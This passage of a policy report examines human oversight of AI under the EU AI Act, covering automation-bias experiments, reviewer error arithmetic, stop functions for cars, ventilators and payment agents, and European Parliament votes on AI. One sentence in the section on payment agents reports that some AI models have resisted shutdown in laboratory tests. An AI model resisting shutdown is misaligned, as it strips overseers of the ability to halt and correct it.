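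People can notice errors much better when they have information that the software lacks. Green describes a US child welfare hotline whose staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores than the correct ones. They could compare each score with the caller's account and the family's records, and a wrong score often did not match them.

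### Judging whether the system is right

Most of the recent experiments on judgement have been in medicine. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, reports the results.

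| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. But the AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would be unusually poor for an actual product, and the radiologists' decisions did not affect real patients.

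Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI advice after a two-week break. The advice improved the estimates overall, but it led experts to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and participants in both groups switched to wrong advice at a rate below 10%.

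*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work. Many participants in the other studies were online workers, who earned more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answer. The evidence for automation bias was much weaker in the survey's studies of experts doing their real tasks.

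*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports similar evidence from a trial in real clinics, where a chatbot prepared cases before patients saw a specialist. A classifier did hardly better than chance at telling these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had worked without the chatbot, so the doctors do not seem to have copied what it wrote. The trial doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake, though, because doctors can write in their own words and still accept a wrong diagnosis.

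The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. A single figure for "human error" would therefore be of little use to a regulator. A hospital can't assume that its own doctors either resemble the 27 radiologists or differ from them.

### The Commission's hiring and lending experiment

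Most medical experiments concern factual errors. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, instead tested whether people correct discrimination, one of the harms Article 14 is meant to prevent.

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" models ignored both.

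The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations, and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the recommendations might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men instead. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair ones did not remove the professionals' existing nationality bias. The professionals were warned and could disagree with the models, but this did not cancel out the models' influence.

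Still, the professionals often disregarded the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard advice because it comes from a machine. It cost the professionals money, because their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. They earned no more than the group without it. A recommendation can therefore change the overall pattern of decisions even if people often ignore it, because a small influence on each of several thousand choices adds up.

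The pay also makes the experiment an imperfect test of Article 14. It rewarded the professionals for choosing strong performers, and nobody had told them that their job was to prevent discrimination. Overseers with that task might do better, although real employers also reward performance. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

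### When review adds more errors than it removes

A reviewer can make a mistake by leaving a wrong decision in place or by overturning a correct one. Beck and colleagues measured both mistakes, but the second is easy to overlook in a debate about oversight.

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions on housing benefit, and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer checks them all and catches half of the wrong ones, which leaves 10. She also wrongly overturns 5% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds 49. After her review, 59 decisions are wrong instead of 20, although she judged 94% of the files correctly.

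Review reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more decisions than she spoils. If *p* is the share of decisions that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those that she catches and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns, the condition is:

*c* × *p* > *f* × (1 − *p*)

When a system makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who catches half of them reduces the total number of errors only if she overturns fewer than about 1% of the correct decisions. If she overturns 5%, she adds 49 errors, more than the 20 she could remove by catching every one.

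| Wrong decisions per 1,000 before review | Share of them caught | Share of correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5% | 59 |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 49 |
| 20 | 50% | 1% | about 20 |
| 20 | 50% | 0.5% | about 15 |
| 20 | 90% | 0.5% | about 7 |
| 100 | 50% | 5% | 95 |
| 200 | 50% | 5% | 140 |

The same reviewer becomes useful once the software gets more than about 9% of decisions wrong. Human review therefore looks most valuable when the software is so inaccurate that the benefits office perhaps should not have bought it. The EDPS warns against treating oversight as a safety net that justifies deploying defective systems.

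The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but they often aren't. A family may lose its home if the software wrongly cuts off its rent benefit, whereas the office loses some money if the reviewer wrongly approves a payment. In the first example she corrects 10 errors and adds 49, so review is still worthwhile if the errors she corrects are, on average, more than 4.9 times as harmful as the ones she adds. The office can also limit her to changing refusals into approvals, so that no family loses its benefit because of her review.

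Review also limits the damage from a sudden failure. If a faulty update made 300 of 1,000 decisions wrong, the same reviewer would reduce that to 185 and would probably notice that something had happened. However, the office could also detect such a jump by checking a small random sample each week, without letting anyone change hundreds of correct decisions in the meantime.

### Having the authority to act

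An overseer who correctly identifies an error may still be unable to act on it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change a person's category, but according to the EDPS, they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

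In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, software compared tax and welfare records and produced demands for repayment. Staff were supposed to check these demands, but many let them through without proper review because their targets rewarded the number of debt notices they issued. A better screen would not have solved this, since the problem was not a failure of attention.

The EDPS therefore lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from research by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the system, the authority to override it, and intentions that suit the role. The last condition is the hardest to write into law. A company can give a recruiter a stop button and every relevant statistic, but she might not stop the system if she expects her manager to be angry about the delay.

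### Ten seconds at 130 km/h

Cars are the clearest example of how little time a person may have to act. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver can override the system at any time but doesn't have to watch the road constantly. When the driver needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and cuts off anything else the driver is watching on the car's own screens.

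The driver normally has at least ten seconds to respond. At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in ten seconds. A driver who was reading a message has to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel within that distance. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the handover and, if nobody responds, to carry out a "minimum risk manoeuvre" by itself, which can end with the car stopping.

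For some hazards, even a quick handover would be too slow. Suppose a lorry drops its load 200 metres ahead of a car that needs about 130 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the car brakes immediately, it stops about 70 metres short of the load. A driver who took over after two seconds would already have covered 72 metres, so she would hit the load even if she braked equally hard. If she took over after ten seconds, the car would already have hit it.

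The regulation preserves the power to override that the European Parliament demanded for all AI, but it also requires the vehicle to handle the situation safely if nobody uses that power. Rules for driverless cars have to go further, because a car with nobody behind the wheel must reach a safe state without handing over control. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, with common safety requirements and a shared method for testing compliance, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

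Even for a car, standing still isn't always safe. The regulation's list of possible stopping places includes the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane. Stopping on the hard shoulder is fairly safe, but stopping in the middle lane at night may cause the accident the manoeuvre is meant to prevent. Some systems can therefore change lanes during the manoeuvre.

### Ventilators and payments

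For some medical devices, stopping is the most dangerous option. Suppose AI adjusts the oxygen and pressure of a hospital ventilator, and a nurse sees the ventilator giving far too much air. If the stop button turned off the whole machine, the patient could suffer brain damage within minutes. The button should turn off only the AI, while the ventilator sounds an alarm and continues with settings that a doctor has approved.

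This state is safe only for a limited time. Nothing is adjusting the pressure any more, so settings that suited the patient at noon may be wrong by three o'clock if the patient's lungs have got worse. The hospital therefore needs someone who can come and take over, and a bag for pumping air by hand in case the ventilator itself has failed. A manufacturer can design the first part of the safe state, but only the hospital can provide the staff.

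A software agent poses the opposite problem. Stopping it is usually harmless, but it may already have done things that nobody can undo. Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers, one payment every two seconds, and a fault makes it pay every invoice twice. If an accountant takes five minutes to notice and stop it, it will have made 150 payments, 75 of them duplicates. If it uses instant euro transfers, which arrive within ten seconds, almost all of that money will already have reached the suppliers. The company can ask for the duplicate payments back, but a supplier close to bankruptcy may not return them.

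Emails are even harder to recall. If an agent sends a patient's test results to the wrong address, stopping it prevents the next mistake but doesn't undo the disclosure. Likewise, a stop command could not have undone the intrusions during the cybersecurity tests of 2026.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause damage. If someone halts it while it is paying wages, half the staff may go without pay, and if it then restarts from the beginning, the other half may be paid twice. A safe state for an agent therefore includes a reliable record of what it has done and a hold on everything it was about to do. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests, so the halt should not depend on the agent's cooperation.

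### Training and warnings

Training is the most common remedy, and the AI Act requires it for the people who oversee high-risk systems. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its own experiment, also recommends training and guidelines on when to override a system.

Training in AI did not fully protect doctors from wrong advice. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations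 for three of the six cases.

The doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Since only half of their cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was presumably about twice as large. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it.

Timely warnings worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 72 doctors who had trained in AI. They received recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of the recommendation for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors without this information, although the true effect could plausibly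 be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The traffic light was based on ratings by three AI models from different families. The doctors therefore improved partly because other models had checked the first one, which fits the sceptics' view that a monitoring program can do some of an overseer's work. This also limits the remedy, because if all the models miss the same error, the light will be green for a wrong recommendation, and the doctor may trust that recommendation more than she would have without a light.

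*Trusting the Tool* summarises evidence that making people decide before they see the AI's answer reduces over-reliance. However, the overseer then has to do the whole task herself, so the company loses most of the time it hoped to save. Explanations help when checking the answer is easier than working it out, for example when hiring software highlights the line in a CV that shows a missing qualification, but in other cases they can make people trust a wrong answer more. The EDPS cites a study of 220 clinicians who chose worse antidepressant treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation.

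### Testing overseers

Regular tests with planted errors, as the Spanish guideline proposes, would show an employer how many errors its staff catch. The tests would also have to include correct decisions, or the employer would reward people who reject everything. In the housing benefit example, the reviewer must overturn fewer than 1% of correct decisions. To be 95% confident that she does, the office would need to see her review about 300 correct decisions without overturning any.

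There is good evidence that some overseers are more accurate than others. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, although they also rejected more correct figures. An employer could use tests to choose overseers or find out who needs help. It is less clear that testing makes anyone more accurate. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect in the same experiment, perhaps because it was only 75 pence, or because people were already trying as hard as they could.

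### Fewer cases per person

The EDPS wants organisations to give overseers enough time for each case. The evidence that this helps is mixed. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure did not make pathologists follow wrong advice more often, but it made the resulting errors larger. In other studies, people under time pressure relied on automation more in some tasks and less in others. In Beck and colleagues' statistical models, people who spent longer on the task were more accurate, but they also overturned more correct figures.

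A better reason to reduce the number of cases is that the reviewer can concentrate on the doubtful ones. Suppose the benefits office can pick out 100 of the 1,000 decisions, perhaps those where the applicant's income varies from month to month, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. If the reviewer catches half of the 15 errors and wrongly overturns 5% of the 85 correct decisions, about 17 decisions are wrong on average, compared with 20 without review and 59 when she checked everything. She also has ten times as long for each file.

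This works only if the office knows where errors are likely. Nobody would notice the five errors among the other 900 decisions, and there might be many more after a software update. The office would still have to check a random sample of those 900 decisions.

### Automatic limits

An automatic limit restricts what a system can do before a person has had time to react. If the company with the faulty payment agent held every transfer for an hour, the accountant who notices the problem after five minutes could cancel all 75 duplicates. The company could also cap the agent's daily spending and require approval for payments to new recipients. The minimum risk manoeuvre is a similar safeguard for cars.

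The case for such limits rests more on arithmetic than on experiments with overseers. If a person needs five minutes to step in and the harm takes two seconds, something else has to prevent it. Limits also still work when an overseer is tired or worried about annoying a manager. But they cover only problems the designer anticipated. A daily cap of €50,000 doesn't stop an agent from sending €49,000 to a fraudster. Delays are also unsuitable for some urgent work, such as dispatching ambulances, where waiting an hour is unacceptable.

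A checklist by EDPS (2026) asks for oversight in proportion to the risk, "fail-safe" processes for high-risk processing, training, and technical safeguards. Green would also require a government agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and to let the public review and approve the plan, before using an algorithm. This would at least shift the burden of proof to the agency. At present, an agency can introduce human review without evidence that it works, and the people who receive wrong decisions have to show that it failed.

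### What would settle the dispute

Employers and authorities could largely determine whether oversight works in a given use by measuring it. They would need to compare the software alone, people alone, and people using the software on the same kind of cases, and count both the errors that people correct and those they introduce. They would have to do this during ordinary work, since the contrast between online workers and experts suggests that a laboratory test may overstate or understate how well oversight works. To test stop functions, they could run unannounced drills and record the time from the start of a simulated fault until everything is in a safe state.

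Such studies would have to be large. If software gets 2% of decisions wrong, an office has to follow 5,000 decisions to see 100 errors. It also has to know which decisions were wrong, and often it can't. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) works through the example of software that scores recorded job interviews. One relevant outcome is how well applicants perform once hired, but nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. An employer could find out by hiring some of them at random, but few employers would want to.

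Fairness is harder still to judge, because people can disagree about what is fair even when they have all the facts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses whether a recruiter overseeing software must adopt its provider's idea of fairness. If she doesn't have to, a court can't tell whether the software influenced her simply by comparing her decisions with a list of correct ones. For now, expert testimony seems to be the only practical way to prove automation bias. Baum and Laux see a similar difficulty in setting a threshold for effective oversight, because there is no objective standard for "safe enough".

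Measurements could show whether an overseer had a fair chance of catching the errors she has to answer for, but they could not refute the moral claim that a person must answer for certain decisions.

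## What divides the European Parliament when it votes on AI

Experiments can show how many errors overseers catch, but not how much control politicians want. Votes are better evidence of that, at least when members vote on control alone, which they rarely do. On 20 January 2021, the Parliament adopted Gilles Lebreton's resolution, which demands that a person always be able to correct, halt or disable an AI system, by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions. Members also voted on separate parts of the resolution, and those results point to narrower disputes about autonomous weapons, face recognition and independent audits, rather than the deep division over human control that the total alone would suggest.

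### Left against right in January 2021

The final vote divided the groups mostly between left and right, according to the roll call of the European Parliament.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0 | 38 | 0 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 0 | 71 | 1 |
| Socialists | 10 | 132 | 0 |
| Renew Europe | 53 | 25 | 18 |
| European People's Party (EPP) | 176 | 1 | 6 |
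| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 49 | 0 | 11 |
| Identity and Democracy | 62 | 1 | 10 |
| Non-attached members | 14 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 364 | 274 | 52 |

Only Renew was seriously divided. Of the members who voted, 96% of the EPP, 85% of Identity and Democracy and 82% of the ECR were in favour, while 93% of the Socialists, 99% of the Greens and everyone in The Left were against.

The EPP, the ECR and Identity and Democracy supplied 287 votes in favour, more than the total against, so the resolution would have passed even if every Renew member had abstained. It would have failed if 46 of the 53 Renew members who supported it had voted against it.

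Votes also differed widely between countries. Polish members supported the resolution by 43 to 7, while French members opposed it by 49 to 29, although Lebreton is French. These differences partly reflect which parties each country had elected. Most Polish members, for example, sat with the ECR or the EPP.

### Separate votes on the same resolution

Before the final vote, members voted separately on seven of the resolution's more than 70 paragraphs, four of which they split into two parts. The results below come from the European Parliament.

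| Paragraph | Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, first part | Human supervision and "the necessity of human intervention" | 668 | 2 | 23 |
| 22, second part | Independent audits and stress tests | 386 | 253 | 54 |
| 28, first part | Discussing autonomous weapons in UN talks | 396 | 257 | 39 |
| 28, second part | An EU role in harmonising national approaches to military AI | 571 | 71 | 51 |
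| 34, disputed words | Autonomous weapons lawful only as a last resort and under strict human control | 360 | 314 | 19 |
| 34, the rest | The paragraph without those words | 664 | 8 | 19 |
| 56, disputed words | Assessing the consequences of a moratorium on face recognition first | 345 | 323 | 25 |
| 56, the rest | The paragraph without those words | 556 | 103 | 34 |

Almost all members supported human intervention in general. Of the 703 members HowTheyVote lists at the time, at most 35 did not vote for the first part of paragraph 22, which concerned human intervention. At least 239 of the 274 members who opposed the whole resolution must therefore have voted for that part. It is very unlikely that these members rejected the resolution because they wanted machines to decide alone.

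This agreement was easy to reach, because the first part of paragraph 22 doesn't specify who must intervene, when or with what powers. The more specific second part calls for an independent authority to supervise high-risk AI used by the state or the military and audit it periodically. By the same calculation, at least 218 members voted for human intervention but against these audits. They may have thought the audits too expensive, or an intrusion into national defence.

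The dispute over weapons was partly about human control itself. The disputed words in paragraph 34 require "strict human control", but they also make autonomous weapons lawful if an army meets the conditions. Supporters of a ban and members who wanted more military freedom therefore both had reason to oppose them. At least 40 of the 314 members who opposed the words did not vote against the whole resolution.

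The closest vote was on face recognition. Parliament kept wording that asked the Commission to assess the consequences of a moratorium and consider one only "depending on the results of this assessment". Without that wording, members would have asked the Commission to consider a moratorium directly. The wording would have been removed if twelve of its supporters had voted the other way. Human oversight would not have resolved this disagreement, because even if a police officer carefully checked every match, the system would still scan the faces of people who are not suspected of anything.

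Members never voted separately on paragraph 3, the halting clause. They could have requested a separate vote, as they did for weapons and face recognition, so the lack of a request suggests that no large faction objected. This is weak evidence because the resolution was not binding, which gave members with doubts about the clause little reason to fight it. Nobody knows whether the clause would have passed as easily as the words on human intervention or as narrowly as those on weapons.

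The 2017 robotics resolution gives only a little more information. Parltrack lists a roll call on the second part of paragraph 3. That paragraph says people must control intelligent machines "at all times", but it also deals with people becoming emotionally attached to robots, and members may have split over that. The final vote on the AI Act in 2024 covered the whole negotiated text, in which the stop function was one clause.

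### The Socialists' explanation

The Socialists (S&D) said in a statement on the day of the 2021 vote that they opposed the report because it crossed "a clear red line on the issue of human control in military use". They had helped to table the 2018 resolution calling for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, and thought the new text weakened it. They also found the report's position on face recognition in public areas too weak.

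They asked for more human control, or at least firmer limits. Marcos Ros Sempere, a Spanish member who followed the report for the group, wanted military AI to be under human oversight "at all times", a phrase also used in the halting clause. Tiemo Wölken, the group's German spokesperson on legal affairs, said AI could assist human decisions "but never lead them". He wanted the Parliament to tell the Commission that public authorities needed a moratorium on face recognition.

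They also objected to the report's authorship. The statement calls it "far right ID Group-led", referring to Identity and Democracy, Lebreton's group. Ros Sempere accused the group of trying, with support from the conservatives, to "muddy the waters" on killer robots.

Mainstream groups in the Parliament often refuse to support texts led by the far right, so the Socialists might have voted for much the same text if an EPP member had drafted it. The Greens and The Left may have had the same motive. A single vote can't separate objections to the wording from objections to the author.

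Other votes suggest that the wording mattered. In October 2021, a report by the Socialist Petar Vitanov on AI in criminal law passed by 377 votes to 248. It opposed automatic face recognition in public spaces, a position the Socialists had found missing in January. The Parliament was still divided, even though the rapporteur was not from the far right. In March 2024, 129 Socialists voted for the AI Act alongside 41 members of Identity and Democracy, so voting with the far right was not enough to deter them.

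### How united each group was

The political scientists Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland measure a group's unity with an agreement index. It takes the largest bloc within the group, whether for, against or abstaining, subtracts half of the group's other votes, and divides the result by all the votes cast in the group:

*agreement index* = (*largest bloc* − ½ × *other votes*) ÷ *all votes*

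The index is 1 if the whole group votes the same way, and 0 if it divides equally between the three choices. A group that splits evenly between for and against, with no abstentions, gets 0.25.

In January 2021, 176 of the EPP's 183 voting members were in favour and seven were not, so its index was (176 − 3.5) ÷ 183, or 0.94. The index was 1 for the Left, 0.98 for the Greens, 0.89 for the Socialists, 0.77 for Identity and Democracy, about 0.73 for the ECR and only 0.33 for Renew.

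The index counts an abstention like any other departure from the majority. The ECR had 49 members in favour, 11 abstaining and none against. If the 11 had voted against, its index would have been the same, although the disagreement would have been more serious. The index also leaves out members who didn't vote, some of whom may have stayed away to avoid breaking with their group.

A high figure means that members voted together, whether or not they agreed. Most members vote by their group's list, so an index of 0.94 may partly reflect how many trusted the list. Renew's low figure is more informative, because it means either that the group had no common line or that many members ignored it.

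### Votes on AI since 2017

The table compares the January 2021 vote with 12 other votes on AI. The last column leaves out abstentions because they don't affect whether a text passes.

| Date | Text | For | Against | Abstained | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Robotics | 451 | 138 | 20 | 77% |
| September 2018 | Autonomous weapons | 566 | 47 | 73 | 92% |
| October 2020 | AI ethics | 559 | 44 | 88 | 93% |
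| January 2021 | AI and international law | 364 | 274 | 52 | 57% |
| October 2021 | AI in criminal law | 377 | 248 | 62 | 60% |
| May 2022 | AI in a digital age | 495 | 34 | 102 | 94% |
| June 2023 | AI Act, Parliament's position | 499 | 28 | 93 | 95% |
| March 2024 | AI Act, final vote | 523 | 46 | 49 | 92% |
| November 2025 | AI in finance | 426 | 182 | 39 | 70% |
| March 2026 | Council of Europe convention | 455 | 101 | 74 | 82% |
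| March 2026 | AI Omnibus, Parliament's position | 569 | 45 | 23 | 93% |
| June 2026 | AI Omnibus, final vote | 423 | 57 | 174 | 88% |
| November 2026 | Institutional aspects of AI | 405 | 133 | 60 | 75% |

For the 2017 result, the table uses figures from the European Parliament's summary, but Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* gives 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The share in favour is about 76% or 77% either way, so the sources differ mainly in the number of abstentions.

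Human control itself does not seem to have divided members, because the texts with the strongest demands for it did not have the narrowest majorities. The 2018 resolution, which called for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control, had the support of 92% of those who voted for or against, according to the European Parliament's figures. In October 2020, when members asked for a law that would let people halt high-risk technologies, the share was 93%. Both texts from 2021 also contained strong demands for human control but received far less support. Face recognition as a subject can't explain the difference by itself, because the October 2020 text covered it too. That text would have let public authorities use the technology within limits, whereas the October 2021 text opposed automatic face recognition in public spaces. In January 2021, members fought over a possible moratorium on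 face recognition and over when autonomous weapons are lawful.

The comparison between 2018 and 2021 is imperfect because the 2019 election changed the Parliament's membership and the British members left when the United Kingdom left the EU in January 2020. But the October 2020 and January 2021 votes were only three months apart, too little time for changes in membership to explain a fall from 93% to 57%.

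Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the Parliament's documents from 2020 to 2024 and found that its narratives about AI also remained largely the same, even after the release of ChatGPT, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Majorities in those years ranged from 57% to 95%. The details of each text are therefore a more likely explanation for this variation than a general change of opinion.

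The 2017 debate on Mady Delvaux's report shows that disputes over AI can concern issues far from human control. The report recommended kill switches, but Agence Europe's account of the vote focused mainly on the Parliament's rejection of her idea of a basic income. Delvaux was disappointed with the amended text and blamed a "coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate". In the explanations of vote published by the European Parliament (2017), Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian Socialist, called liability for damage a central issue. Another supporter mentioned changes in the workplace and the safety of people who work near robots.

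The share in favour of the AI Act fell only from 95% in June 2023 to 92% in March 2024, even though lawmakers had softened its most disputed ban between the two votes. The position adopted in June 2023 included a "full ban" on AI for biometric surveillance, according to the European Parliament. By March 2024, this had become limits on police use. Members who opposed police use of face recognition could vote against a resolution without losing anything else they wanted, but rejecting the AI Act would also have meant losing its bans on social scoring and its duties for high-risk systems.

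The November 2025 resolution on finance is a partial exception, because face recognition and weapons can't explain the 182 votes against it. Members stressed that fully autonomous AI in finance should be under human oversight, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*. Some opponents may have disliked that demand, but the resolution also covered financial institutions' use of AI more widely, including credit scoring, and they could have objected to many other parts of it.

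### Left, right and the powers of the EU

The next table shows the group results for three recent votes, in the order for, against and abstained. The agreement index is in brackets.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | Council of Europe convention, March 2026 | AI Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 4–21–4 (0.59) | 42–0–1 (0.97) | 8–31–2 (0.63) |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 (0.86) | 47–0–0 (1) | 35–2–9 (0.64) |
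| Socialists | 129–0–1 (0.99) | 116–0–0 (1) | 114–4–11 (0.83) |
| Renew Europe | 80–2–7 (0.85) | 69–0–0 (1) | 57–0–11 (0.76) |
| EPP | 153–1–4 (0.95) | 164–0–0 (1) | 167–0–1 (0.99) |
| ECR | 38–8–13 (0.47) | 3–11–63 (0.73) | 13–0–62 (0.74) |
| Identity and Democracy | 41–1–11 (0.66) | – | – |
| Patriots for Europe | – | 0–56–7 (0.83) | 20–6–51 (0.49) |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | – | 0–25–0 (1) | 0–0–22 (1) |
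| Non-attached members | 20–7–9 | 14–9–3 | 9–14–5 |

Renew, which had been very divided in January 2021, voted unanimously for the Council of Europe convention. The ECR's two figures for 2026 show that it was also fairly united, but most of its members abstained.

Hix, Noury and Roland studied the Parliament's roll-call votes from 1979 to 2001 in *Dimensions of Politics in the European Parliament* (2006) and found that the main division was between left and right. A second, weaker division concerned European integration (how much power the EU should have) and whether a member's party was in government at home. The votes on AI fit this pattern fairly well.

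The January 2021 resolution mostly divided left from right. But the EPP joined the Socialists, Renew, the Greens and The Left in supporting the convention, and no member of these five groups voted against it, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Europe of Sovereign Nations and most of the Patriots opposed it, while most of the ECR abstained.

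The radical right probably objected more to who would make the rules than to human oversight itself. Two years earlier, three-quarters of Identity and Democracy's voting members had supported the AI Act, including its provision for a stop function. Patriots for Europe is a different group, but it too favours national control over many policies, and in this vote members were deciding whether the EU as a whole should join a treaty.

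The Left's votes are just as hard to explain by human control alone. Of its voting members, 72% opposed the AI Act and 98% supported the convention. Both require some form of oversight, but the Act also lets the police use face recognition in some cases, which the left of the Parliament had opposed in 2021. This plausibly explains the difference, though it may not have been the main reason for every member.

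Members also sounded more united in debate than they were in votes. Soares found broad support for international cooperation when members discussed global AI governance in October 2026. Michael McNamara, a former rapporteur for the AI Omnibus, said Europeans had to talk to people they disagreed with, "and that means talking to China". But 101 members had voted against an international AI treaty in March, and supporting talks does not commit a member to the resulting treaty.

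The resolution of 12 November 2026, which passed by 405 votes to 133 according to The Brussels Times, raises a similar problem. It opposes purely automated political decisions but also calls for new rights in the EU's Charter, a parliamentary AI observatory and a preference for European tools. A member who wanted to keep AI out of politics but opposed giving the EU more powers could easily have voted against it.

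### Abstaining on the AI Omnibus

Support for the AI Omnibus fell from 569 votes in March 2026 to 423 in June, while abstentions rose from 23 to 174. According to the European Parliament's figures, only 68 members voted against or abstained in March, so at least 106 of those who abstained in June had either voted for the Parliament's own version in March or missed that vote.

In June, 78% of the abstentions came from three groups on the right. The European Parliament's roll call records 62 in the ECR, 51 among the Patriots and 22 in Europe of Sovereign Nations.

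The amendments the ECR tabled before the vote suggest that it wanted the law to go further. According to Pisonero Hernàndez, in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules*, one would have explicitly excluded research, testing and development from the AI Act until an AI system or model goes on the market. Another would have classed a system as high-risk only if it had a genuine safety function. Under the Parliament's procedure, neither would come to a vote if the deal won a large majority. ECR members therefore had to take the deal as it stood, and by abstaining they could let the delay go ahead without endorsing the rest. This is an inference from the amendments, but it fits the ECR's earlier complaints about obligations that companies could not meet.

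The Patriots tabled a motion to reject the deal, yet only six of their 77 voting members voted against the deal itself, and 20 voted for it. Many of them probably liked the alternative even less, because if the law had failed, the original duties for high-risk systems would have begun on 2 August.

Abstaining carried little risk of defeating the deal. The EPP, the Socialists, Renew and the Greens provided 373 votes in favour, so it would have passed even if all 174 abstainers had voted against it. Members who expect a text to pass can abstain to show their displeasure without having to face the consequences of its defeat.

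Of the 73 French members who took part in the vote, 57 abstained. Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Omnibus*, reports that the French delegations of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, unlike most of their groups. She adds that the French Socialists voted against the deal, but only four Socialists from any country did so in the recorded vote. The French abstainers came from rival parties, so a national concern may have influenced some of them, but they could also have had opposite complaints.

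Abstentions had risen less sharply in the earlier committee votes. The two responsible committees adopted the Parliament's draft position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. They approved the final deal on 2 June by 93 to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). Abstentions rose from 7% to 13% in committee, compared with a rise from 4% to 27% in the plenary.

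On the left, the Greens and The Left largely agreed about the text, including its faults, but voted differently. Both had opposed reopening the AI Act, and both welcomed the new ban on nudification apps. Yet 35 of the 46 Greens who voted supported the deal, while 31 of The Left's 41 opposed it. The Greens perhaps valued the ban more, or expected a worse deal if this one failed.

### The Council's vote

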